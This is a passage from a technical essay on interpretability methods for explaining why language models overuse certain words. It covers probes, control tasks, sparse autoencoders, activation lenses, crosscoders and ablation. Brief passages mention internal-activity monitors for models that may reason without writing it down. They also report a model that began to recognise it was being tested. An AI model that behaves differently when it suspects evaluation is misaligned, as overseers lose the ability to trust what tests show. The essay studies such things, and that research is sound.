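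Some users remember noticing the word before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, but this doesn't rule out the constitution as a cause, because Anthropic could have trained earlier models on drafts. Users have also noticed the word in Gemini and GPT-5, which makes the constitution less likely to be the only cause.

Anthropic could test the reward by having the grading model score the same answers with and without "genuinely". If the word raised the score, Anthropic could replace it with "truly" throughout the constitution and grade the answers again. If the preference for "genuinely" disappeared, it would have come from the constitution's wording. If it remained, the grading model would probably have had the preference already.

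A reward for sounding like the constitution should also favour other words that the document uses unusually often, such as "insofar" and "latitude", where they fit. People without access to the rewards could check this by counting those words in answers from successive versions of Claude.

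## Probing for a concept behind the word

A word that spread because of a reward can still express an idea the model represents. "Goblin", for example, may stand for a small hidden fault. Reward audits can't detect that idea, but researchers can look for it in the model's internal activity, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from that activity.

### Training a linear probe

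At each layer and each position in a text, the model's activity is a list of numbers, h. A linear probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · h + b)))

Here a is the list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the idea is present. The researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, y = 1 where the idea is present and y = 0 where it is absent, and records h for each. Training then adjusts a and b to minimise

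−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

which penalises confident mistakes most. The model itself doesn't change. A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred texts perfectly whatever their labels are, so the researcher scores it on new texts. The usual score is accuracy, the share of texts that the probe labels correctly. Another is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random text with the idea above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

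### Four kinds of text

A probe trained to distinguish texts with "load-bearing" from texts without it could score perfectly by detecting the word alone. To find the idea behind the word, a researcher needs texts in which one occurs without the other.

| Text | Example | Probe that detects the idea | Probe that detects the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea with the word | "Three services read this file at startup. It's load-bearing." | High | High |
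| Idea with synonyms | "The second proof uses this lemma twice, so it depends on it." | High | Low |
| Word in another sense | "The architect kept the wall because it was load-bearing." | Low | High |
| Neither | "The second proof is shorter than this lemma, so she taught it first." | Low | Low |

The researcher trains the probe only on texts that express the concept through synonyms and texts that contain neither the concept nor the word, so the word never appears in the training data. These two sets should match in subject and length. Otherwise the probe might learn to distinguish texts about software from texts about cooking, instead of detecting the concept of dependence.

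In texts that contain "load-bearing", the researcher reads the model's activations just before the word. The model has not yet received the word as input, but it may already be predicting it, and a probe could detect that prediction rather than the concept. Reading the activations several words earlier reduces this risk, provided the text has already made clear that one thing depends on another.

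The wall texts also help to check whether the probe is responding to the upcoming word, since a high score on them could mean that it is. But they are an imperfect contrast, because a load-bearing wall does hold up part of the house, and a probe for dependence might reasonably respond to that. "Goblin" offers a cleaner contrast, because a monster in a fantasy game has little in common with a fault that crashes a program once in a thousand runs.

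A probe for the idea should also work on wording that wasn't in its training data. The researcher can train it on "depends on" and "relies on" and test it on "underpins" and "would collapse without", then on French sentences such as "tout le reste en dépend". If it works in French, it has probably learned more than a set of English phrases, but the model may still represent the idea through English words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study from Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Directions tied to the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced them with the directions for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

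### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may score highly because it has memorised the labels of individual words, not because the model represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a check for this that researchers still use. They assigned each distinct word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels had no connection to grammar or meaning, the probe could succeed at this control task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

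Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real labels.

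For "load-bearing", a researcher could give a random label to each phrase in the dataset, such as "depends on" or "is shorter than". If the probe for dependence scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on the random ones, it could have done nearly as well by memorising phrases, so the 92% is weak evidence that the model has learned the concept of dependence. With 200 test texts, the standard error of the four-point gap is about three points, so the gap could also easily be chance. If the probe instead scores 55% on the random labels, close to the 50% expected from guessing, memorised phrases can't explain most of its success on the real ones.

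A control probe can test for memorisation only if its random labels are assigned to something that recurs across sequences. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task with two possible answers. This shuffling leaves nothing for a probe to memorise and reuse on new sequences, so these near-chance scores don't show that the real probe avoided memorising.

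A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used controls for a suspected shortcut, position in the chain of thought. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For "load-bearing", the most likely shortcut is the text's subject, so a researcher could shuffle the labels separately among texts about software and among texts about mathematics.

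*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random labels. That score would have made it look the least selective of the methods compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A good score on random labels can come from the model's activity as well as from the probe, because the activity contains the identity of each word.

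When selectivity is low, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers can't tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a concept is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the model's activity. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule gets a worse score even if its accuracy is high.

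Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. The layer where a probe for "load-bearing" is most accurate might therefore be the one where individual words are easiest to recognise.

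### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the idea that the researcher chose. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activity into features without any labels. In a common version, it calculates

f = TopK(E h + c)

ĥ = D f + d

where E, D, c and d are learned. The list f contains one number for each feature, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activity from those few features, and training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 64 times as many features as there were numbers in h, with 32 active at a time.

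To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large text collection and ask a language model what the passages that most activate the feature have in common. They also estimate which words the feature promotes by multiplying its direction by the stored list u(w) for each word w, although later layers can alter the effect. A concept feature for dependence should be active on "everything relies on this" as well as on "load-bearing", whereas a say-the-word feature should promote "load-bearing" far more than any synonym.

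The label given to a feature depends on the text collection. If a model uses "load-bearing" in about half the passages where it expresses dependence, a labeller working from the model's own writing may name a concept feature after the word. Using human text, where the word is rarer, reduces this problem. Labels can also be too narrow. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the site Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

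To score a feature's label, researchers give a language model passages with certain tokens marked and ask whether the marks match the label. Heap and colleagues tested whether high scores show that a network learned anything. They trained autoencoders on open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels.

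In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, the scores for random copies overlapped with those for the trained version. The random copies did worse in smaller models. Scores fell close to chance only in a separate control, in which the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced the input with fresh noise each time a token occurred. They suggest that a random network may preserve patterns already in its input. The same token always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so an autoencoder could find a neat feature for "bearing" even in an untrained network.

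The features did differ in how many tokens activated them. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, −Σ q(t) log q(t), where q(t) is the share of a feature's activity that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if all activity falls on one token and 3 if spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, but in the random copies it tended to stay low. A feature active only on "load-bearing" is therefore poor evidence of a learned concept, while one also active on "relies", "underpins" and "foundation" is better evidence, provided those uses share a meaning. The version with noise as input also had high entropy, so activity on a variety of tokens is not enough to show that a feature reflects a learned concept.

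Random copies are also a useful control for probes. If a probe for dependence scores 92% on the trained model and 88% on a random copy, most of its success comes from the words in the text rather than from what the model learned about them.

The need for autoencoders is in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes much of the earlier evidence that neurons mix unrelated functions to design flaws in an old image model and weak research tools, but presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, a researcher could look for dependence in the model's own neurons and avoid the errors that an autoencoder introduces.

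### Tools that put activity into words

Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activity makes it more likely to write. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in h would alter the final layer at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. Apart from a normalising step, a word's score is

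s(w) = u(w) · (J h)

Unlike the ordinary next-word score, this one includes effects on words much later in the text. The averaging is meant to pick up what the activity would make the model write across many contexts.

The lens's readings depend on the layer. In Sonnet 4.5, it gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers, then mostly ideas relevant to the task until about 92% of the way through, and predictions of the next token in the last few layers. In one test, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly". Partway through "crookedly", the middle layers gave "orange" and the final layers gave "edly", the rest of the word.

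This suggests a way to tell an idea the model is using from a word it is about to write. "Goblin" may stand for an idea if it shows up in the middle layers while the model is diagnosing a fault, but it is probably just the next word if it shows up only in the last layers. However, words can also appear early because the model is planning to use them, so a word chosen for its sound can look like an idea. When Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a couplet after "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, well before the model wrote it as the rhyme.

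The lens is also limited here because it defines each direction by the word it promotes. Suppose a reward has taught a model to write "goblin" where it once wrote "intermittent fault". The activity for an intermittent fault now promotes "goblin", so the lens may list "goblin" even though the idea is the same as before. Related words in the list can help to interpret it. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". If "goblin" appeared with "bug" and "glitch", the activity would more likely represent a fault than just the word "goblin".

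The basic lens covers only single tokens, so it would miss "load-bearing" in a model that splits that word into several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer expressions. In October 2026, Anthropic presented preliminary results from an improved version, the J++ lens, which leaves noisy positions out of the average and finds intermediate ideas more reliably.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's internal activity in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activity h into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild h from that text. Reinforcement learning rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds h accurately. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80%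 of the variance in the activity.

These descriptions mix ideas with upcoming words. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the first copy on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked it to identify what a language model would use to predict the text that follows, including the words the model would expect. For a couplet that began with a man grabbing a carrot, the description at the end of the first line mentioned both a poem about an animal and the likely rhyme "rabbit". A description that includes "load-bearing" could therefore refer to the idea of dependence or to the upcoming word itself.

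One experiment shows that the descriptions can capture more than the next word. Researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number but indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the change back into activity and added it to the model's own activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't include any particular number.

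The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source the passage never mentioned. Broad themes and claims that recurred at several positions were more often correct than specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the copy of the model that writes the descriptions could infer things that the activity doesn't contain.

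The copy that writes the descriptions probably has the same verbal habits as the original model. If Claude overuses "load-bearing", its copy may use the word to describe any activity related to importance. Checking whether h can still be reconstructed from the description without the word would help only a little, because the exact wording seems to matter little: paraphrasing whole descriptions made reconstruction only slightly worse. The descriptions are therefore better evidence of a theme than of the word the model uses for it.

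Anthropic's interpretability team wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that improving, evaluating and deploying these monitors is more urgent because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. A monitor that sometimes raises a false alarm can still be useful, because someone can investigate. With the same error rate, researchers studying an overused word could reach the wrong answer if they took each description of the model's internal activity at face value.

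### Why finding the concept is weak evidence

Even a perfect probe would not show why a model overuses a word, because researchers can decode the meaning of nearly every ordinary word from a capable model. The model has read "goblin" and "load-bearing" in many contexts and needs their meanings to predict the surrounding text. A probe should therefore succeed whether the model overuses the word because it often needs the idea or because a reward favoured the word.

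Bayes' rule shows how little such a result should change anyone's mind. The odds that semantic need explains the overuse, relative to a training artefact, change by a factor of

P(probe succeeds | semantic need) / P(probe succeeds | training artefact)

Suppose a probe for the concept would succeed 99% of the time if the overused word reflects a learned concept, and 95% of the time if it is a training artefact. Success would then multiply the odds of a learned concept by only 1.04. Failure would divide them by five, but a probe can also fail because the researcher used too few texts or read the wrong layer.

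Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a concept and a training artefact occurred together. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activity mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The model had a concept that made its choice of language look sensible, but faulty data had produced the habit.

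A model can also represent information without using it for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and replaced the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, but kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue it. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, but only the naming task depended on it. A probe might likewise detect the concept of dependence before "load-bearing" even if the model would have written the word without that representation.

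The lens can also miss an idea that guides routine writing. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers for their length. When asked how long a line was, the model answered correctly and the numbers appeared.

A probe is more informative when it measures how often the idea comes before the word. Suppose a probe for the idea of dependence is right 92% of the time, whether or not the idea is present, and detects it before 300 of 1,000 uses of "load-bearing". After correcting for the probe's errors, only about 260 uses followed the idea, which would be good evidence that the model often uses the word without it. If the idea came before nearly every use, the researcher could rule that out, but a reward could still have made the model choose "load-bearing" over its synonyms.

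The same probe would be much less useful for measuring how often paragraphs express the idea. If 1% of 10,000 paragraphs express dependence, it correctly flags 92 and wrongly flags 792. The researcher can correct for false alarms only if they know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If that rate were 7% and the researcher assumed 8%, the corrected estimate would be below zero.

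## Comparing internal features before and after post-training

A probe that finds the idea of dependence in an assistant would probably find it in the base model too, so the probe can't show what post-training changed. Model diffing compares the internal activity of the base model and the assistant, usually on the same text. It can help show whether post-training created a feature, made an existing feature active more often, or strengthened the link between an existing feature and the word.

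### Three changes that raise a word's score

Suppose a feature is active with strength f at some position, and each unit of strength adds c to the score of "load-bearing". The feature then adds fc to the score. If post-training changes the two numbers to f′ and c′, the score changes by

f′c′ − fc = (f′ − f)c + f′(c′ − c)

The first term comes from the feature's increased activity, f, and the second from its stronger connection to the word. If activity and connection strength both start at 1, doubling either one adds 1 to the word's score and multiplies its odds by about 2.7, so the output alone can't show which one changed. If the feature is new, f was zero everywhere in the base model.

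| Change | What a comparison would find | Explanations it fits |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | Only the assistant has it | A compact label, if it responds to an idea; a reward, model-written data or drift, if it only promotes the word |
| Old concept feature active more often | Both models have it, but it is active in more places in the assistant | Greater semantic need, or a lower threshold for detecting the idea |
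| Old concept feature tied more tightly to the word | It is equally active in both models but raises the word's score more in the assistant | A reward or training data that favours the word over its synonyms |

None of these findings identifies the cause by itself, because a reward, imitation or chance could each strengthen the link between the idea of dependence and "load-bearing".

### How a crosscoder compares two models

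Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on each model, but they would then have to match two lists of features. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, learns one list for both models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

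Both models read the same text, and the researchers record their activity at the same layer for each token. The crosscoder combines the two records into a single list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds each model's activity from that list:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

Each feature j has one strength per token but two output vectors, d_j,base and d_j,chat. Training adjusts the crosscoder to make both reconstructions accurate with few active features. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activity, its output vector for the base model should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

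R = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

R is 0 for a feature that only the base model has, 0.5 for one that both models have equally, and 1 for one that only the chat model has. If the lengths are 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, R is 0.95. Minder and colleagues labelled features with R above 0.9 "chat-only".

### Shared features that look new

A high R can be an artefact of how researchers train the crosscoder. The original version keeps few features active by adding a penalty proportional to f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look new.

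In what they call complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces the base model's vector to zero although the base model has the feature. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a model's activity contains an amount a of its direction. The crosscoder chooses the vector's length ℓ to minimise

(a − ℓ)² + λℓ

where λ is the size of the penalty. The best length is a − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ at 0.4, an amount of 1 in the chat model gives a length of 0.8, while an amount of 0.2 in the base model gives zero. The feature then looks new, but post-training only made it five times as strong.

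In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses different features to reconstruct the same concept in the two models. A shared feature with strength f and vectors d_base and d_chat adds f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) to the penalty. Two separate features with the same strength and vectors add the same amount, so the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features that pointed in the same direction.

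One proposed replacement for the penalty is a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, an average of 100 per token. This removes the pressure to shrink vectors. It also discourages duplicate features, because they take up places that the crosscoder could use for something else.

Latent scaling is a check for whether a feature that seems unique to the chat model also exists in the base model. It finds the multiple of the feature's contribution to the chat model that best fits the base model's activity, once for the part of that activity that the crosscoder rebuilt and once for the part it missed. It then divides each multiple by the corresponding one for the chat model. High ratios mean that the base model has the feature too.

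The crosscoder with the original penalty labelled 3,176 features chat-only, but most of them failed this check, while most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK version passed. Minder and colleagues then added features to the base model's activity and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of a reply, adding the half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest R closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's word probabilities, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, R did not predict which features would close more of the gap.

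The new features they describe respond to situations, such as a user stating something false, asking about the model's feelings or requesting a summary. About 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Post-training could therefore set the tone of a reply before its first word. A researcher who examined features only where "goblin" occurs could miss the one that made the word likely.

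A crosscoder can also miss a feature for a rare word because it does little to improve the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences between the models and trained the crosscoder to predict those differences. They tested it on ten models, each trained to have a narrow habit such as repeating a false claim about baking. It found a feature that influenced the habit in all ten, while older versions did so in four to six. When they compared two identical copies of a Llama model, the relative vector lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false differences.

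When Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, they recovered more of the real differences in artificial data but usually also got more false positives. Their method can compare models with different designs, so a researcher could use it on two open models that differ in how much they use a word.

To test whether a feature existed before training, Kassem and colleagues also added its direction to the original model's activations. The original model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once they added the direction, so its later layers could already respond to it. This doesn't show that the model ever used the direction without intervention, since adding a strong enough cake-related direction might make any model talk about cakes.

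### Old features active in new places

Post-training may mostly change when existing features are active, which Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues call feature drift (*Feature Drift*, 2026). They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then used them to reconstruct the activity of the corresponding chat models. The share of variance the autoencoders failed to explain rose by about 5% when the text changed from web pages to chats, and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. Features learned from the base model therefore described most of the chat model's activity.

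One explanation is that the two models' activity is nearly identical. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same web text and selected the tokens where their activity differed most, about 13% to 17% of the total. Even there, the autoencoder's error was only 30% to 70% as large as the difference between the models. But of all the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. If each model had 100 active features, they would share between 18 and 67. In a case study of how chat models refuse certain requests, the researchers confirmed that features whose activity had drifted influenced refusal.

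These results show that post-training reuses many features, but they don't rule out new ones. With an error of up to 70% of the difference, the post-trained model could still have features that the base model lacked. The overlap is also low partly because the analysis used the tokens with the largest differences. Keeping exactly 100 features can exaggerate the turnover, because a small change in strength can push a feature below the cut-off.

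A standard crosscoder can't measure drift, because it gives each feature a single strength for both models. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they could not distinguish new features from old ones now active in different places. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a crosscoder on three models: a small "student" before training, the same student after training, and a larger or better-trained "teacher" that had scored every token the student wrote. To read one version of the student, they put its activity into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. Any difference in a feature's activity between the two versions then had to come from the student.

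Yu and colleagues compared the features of each version on the same 3 million tokens. In three experiments, training created no features, and the activation rates of at least 98% of the frequently used ones changed by less than 20%. In one experiment, the largest changes were concentrated in features for words that direct reasoning. A feature active on "Wait" became active 35% less often, and one active on "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often. The teacher model's rates for these features were 34% lower and 52% higher than the original student's, so training had moved the student towards the teacher's rates.

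These features may recognise the words in text rather than cause the model to write them, so the result is only indirect evidence about overuse. It also comes from one small model's mathematical reasoning. Yu and colleagues cite other work in which training on a stronger model's solutions did create new features.

Researchers can also track features during reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) correlates each feature's average activity with the reward as training proceeds. The features that rose with the reward mostly marked formatting and reasoning steps. One that was active on paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93. The same calculation could show whether a feature that makes the model say the overused word rises with the reward, but any two quantities that increase steadily during training will be correlated, even if neither affects the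 other.

### Greater need or a lower threshold

If a feature for dependence is active more often in the assistant than in the base model, the assistant may be writing about dependence more often, or the feature may activate on weaker evidence. Running both models on engineers' text and on the assistant's text can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the feature is active in 1% of sentences when the base model reads the engineers' text. If the rate is also 1% when the assistant reads that text, but 3% when either model reads the assistant's text, the assistant writes about dependence more often. If the rate is 3% when the assistant reads the engineers' text, the feature's threshold has fallen, because the text is the same.

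A lower threshold may mean that the assistant has become better at reading code and detects dependence that the base model missed. To check this, the researcher could ask people to label the sentences where only the assistant's feature was active, without telling them why those sentences were chosen. If most of the sentences describe something that other parts depend on, the assistant has become more accurate. If most describe things that are merely important, training has broadened the feature.

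A lower threshold can also increase semantic need. An assistant that detects dependence in more places will write about it more often, and people who label its paragraphs will then find more that call for the word. Need would appear to explain the overuse in their counts, even though a change in training created that need.

### The same idea tied to a different output

Post-training can also change how a model uses information without greatly changing the information itself. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not, and the models often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity (how well they separated the groups, in standard deviations)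 by an average of 0.34. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change occurred during training on example answers.

Post-training had the opposite effect when the task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled examples about authorship to one set of training data. The answers shifted toward the labels, while probe results on the text itself changed little.

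By analogy, a few thousand examples might teach a model to use "load-bearing" for an idea it already has. But Laubrock's results concern judgements, not vocabulary. To test the word directly, a researcher could again compare the two models' scores for "load-bearing" and a synonym, but only in contexts where the dependence feature is equally active in both models. A shift towards "load-bearing" then couldn't be explained by greater activity in that feature, although other features could still have contributed.

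The change can occur in layers far from the output. Laubrock combined layers from different checkpoints and found that the early layers caused much of the change in judgements of authorship. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) describes checking an apparent change in the late layers by running the post-trained model's late layers on the output of the base model's earlier layers. If "load-bearing" still becomes more likely, the late layers can produce the preference without changes earlier in the model; otherwise, they depend on those changes.

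### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simpler comparison called the Activation Difference Lens. They ran a model before and after extra training on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, recorded the activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position:

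δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

The researchers converted δ into a list of words, partly by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever it receives. They also added δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. With δ added, a model trained on false claims about baking brought up cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The study covered 33 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six on bad advice and one to express a love of cats. The other six had been trained to play a guessing game by giving hints about a hidden word, such as "gold", without saying it. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on its type and the model.

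The researchers then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model's training had been about. It identified the general subject in 91% of cases when allowed up to five questions to the models. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even though it could ask 50 questions. However, agents without the results did well on the guessing-game models, whose answers readily revealed the game, so those cases are weaker evidence that the method can find a word nobody would otherwise notice.

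The traces probably arose because every training example had the same subject, so the models could reduce their errors by always representing it. Restoring the original model's activity along δ made the trained models worse at predicting their training text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, even at one unrelated sample for every ten training samples. With equal amounts of unrelated and training text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject.

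Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues therefore caution against using narrowly trained models as stand-ins for ordinary post-training. When they compared the base and chat versions of three models, they found no clear trace except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the method listed seven Chinese expressions with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". Post-training might have made these phrases more common, but the researchers couldn't check without Qwen's training data.

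If δ pointed to "load-bearing" on unrelated text, that would suggest training had made the word or its idea more available whatever the subject. This would favour a reward or repetitive training data over semantic need as the explanation. As with the Jacobian lens, related words in the list, such as "depends" and "underpins", would suggest that the trace concerned the idea and not only the word. Finding no trace would be only weak evidence against a training effect, because ordinary post-training mixes many subjects and seems to leave no clear trace of this kind. Training might also have strengthened the connection between dependence and "load-bearing" in a way that appears only in text about dependence.

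### Access, mixed stages and scattered changes

Model diffing needs access to the internal activity of both models, so only their developers can use it on Claude or ChatGPT. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how, during training, the model began to show signs of recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic could look for a feature for "load-bearing" in the same way.

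Even with both models, researchers may not be able to tell which part of training caused a change. *Same Targets, Different Computation* points out that released models differ in their data, training objective, amount of change and history at once. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the reasoning branch of Olmo 3, for example, was trained on about 2.3 million example traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then on preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of these three stages, researchers would also need to compare the checkpoints in between.

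*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found different patterns in two models. After OLMo 2 7B was trained on example answers, it failed to recall information from the prompt 58 times per 400 attempts, down from 194, and a probe's accuracy rose from 79% to 95%. In an Olmo 3 model that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on code, recall fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe showed no clear trend. A model's output and internal information can therefore change together or separately, so a result from one training stage or model may not apply to another.

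Small changes spread over many features are harder to find. If 200 features each added 0.015 to the score of "load-bearing", they would add 3 in total and multiply the word's odds by about 20, though each feature would look almost unchanged. Crosscoders also miss part of the difference between models. In the Gemma comparison, all the BatchTopK features combined closed 78% of the gap in word probabilities near the start of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. Most uses of an overused word come later in a reply, where the crosscoder explains less.

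## Removing or amplifying the feature and the word

Model diffing can show that a feature became stronger during training, but a feature can be active wherever "load-bearing" appears without helping to produce it. To find out whether it does, researchers remove the feature (ablation) or change its strength (steering) while the model writes, and see what happens to the text. They can also ban the word from the output without changing the model's activations directly.

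### Subtracting a direction

Suppose a feature has the direction v, scaled to length 1, and the model's activity at some position is h. The product h · v is the amount of v in h, and ablation subtracts it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If v has length 1, subtracting (h · v)v from h gives a vector h′ with no component along v, because h′ · v = h · v − (h · v)(v · v) = 0. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4).

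If the researcher ablates the feature after the last layer, they can calculate the effect on each word directly. A word's score is u(w) · h, so ablation changes it by −(h · v)(u(w) · v). Suppose h · v is 2, and u(w) · v is 1.5 for "load-bearing" and 0.1 for "essential". The scores fall by 3 and 0.2, which divides the odds of "load-bearing" against "essential" by about 16. If the researcher ablates the feature in an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the change, so the researcher has to run the model to see the effect.

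The formula can also remove part of other features. A model has far more features than h has numbers, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If a feature for importance has strength 10 and its direction overlaps with v by 0.3, ablating v also subtracts 3 units that came from the importance feature. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher can subtract only the strength that the autoencoder assigns to the target feature, but the result then depends on how accurate that estimate is.

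Steering adds a chosen amount s of the direction:

h′ = h + sv

Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature to write the word, while steering tests whether amplifying the feature makes the model write the word more often. Ablation is usually better evidence about overuse because it removes an effect the feature already had. Strong steering can push the feature far beyond its normal range and give it effects it never has in ordinary writing.

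Any disturbance can make a model write worse, so researchers also need controls. Ablating a random direction is a weak control because it removes almost nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers, and its component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 as long as h itself. A fairer control is to subtract a random vector as long as the one the ablation removed. Ablating an unrelated feature that is active about as often and as strongly as the one being tested is better still, because the model may be less sensitive to random directions than to those it uses.

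The researcher should also measure performance on unrelated tasks. If ablating the feature for dependence makes the model worse at finding which files a program relies on but not at arithmetic, the loss is specific. If the model gets worse at both, the ablation has probably damaged it in general.

### What each explanation predicts

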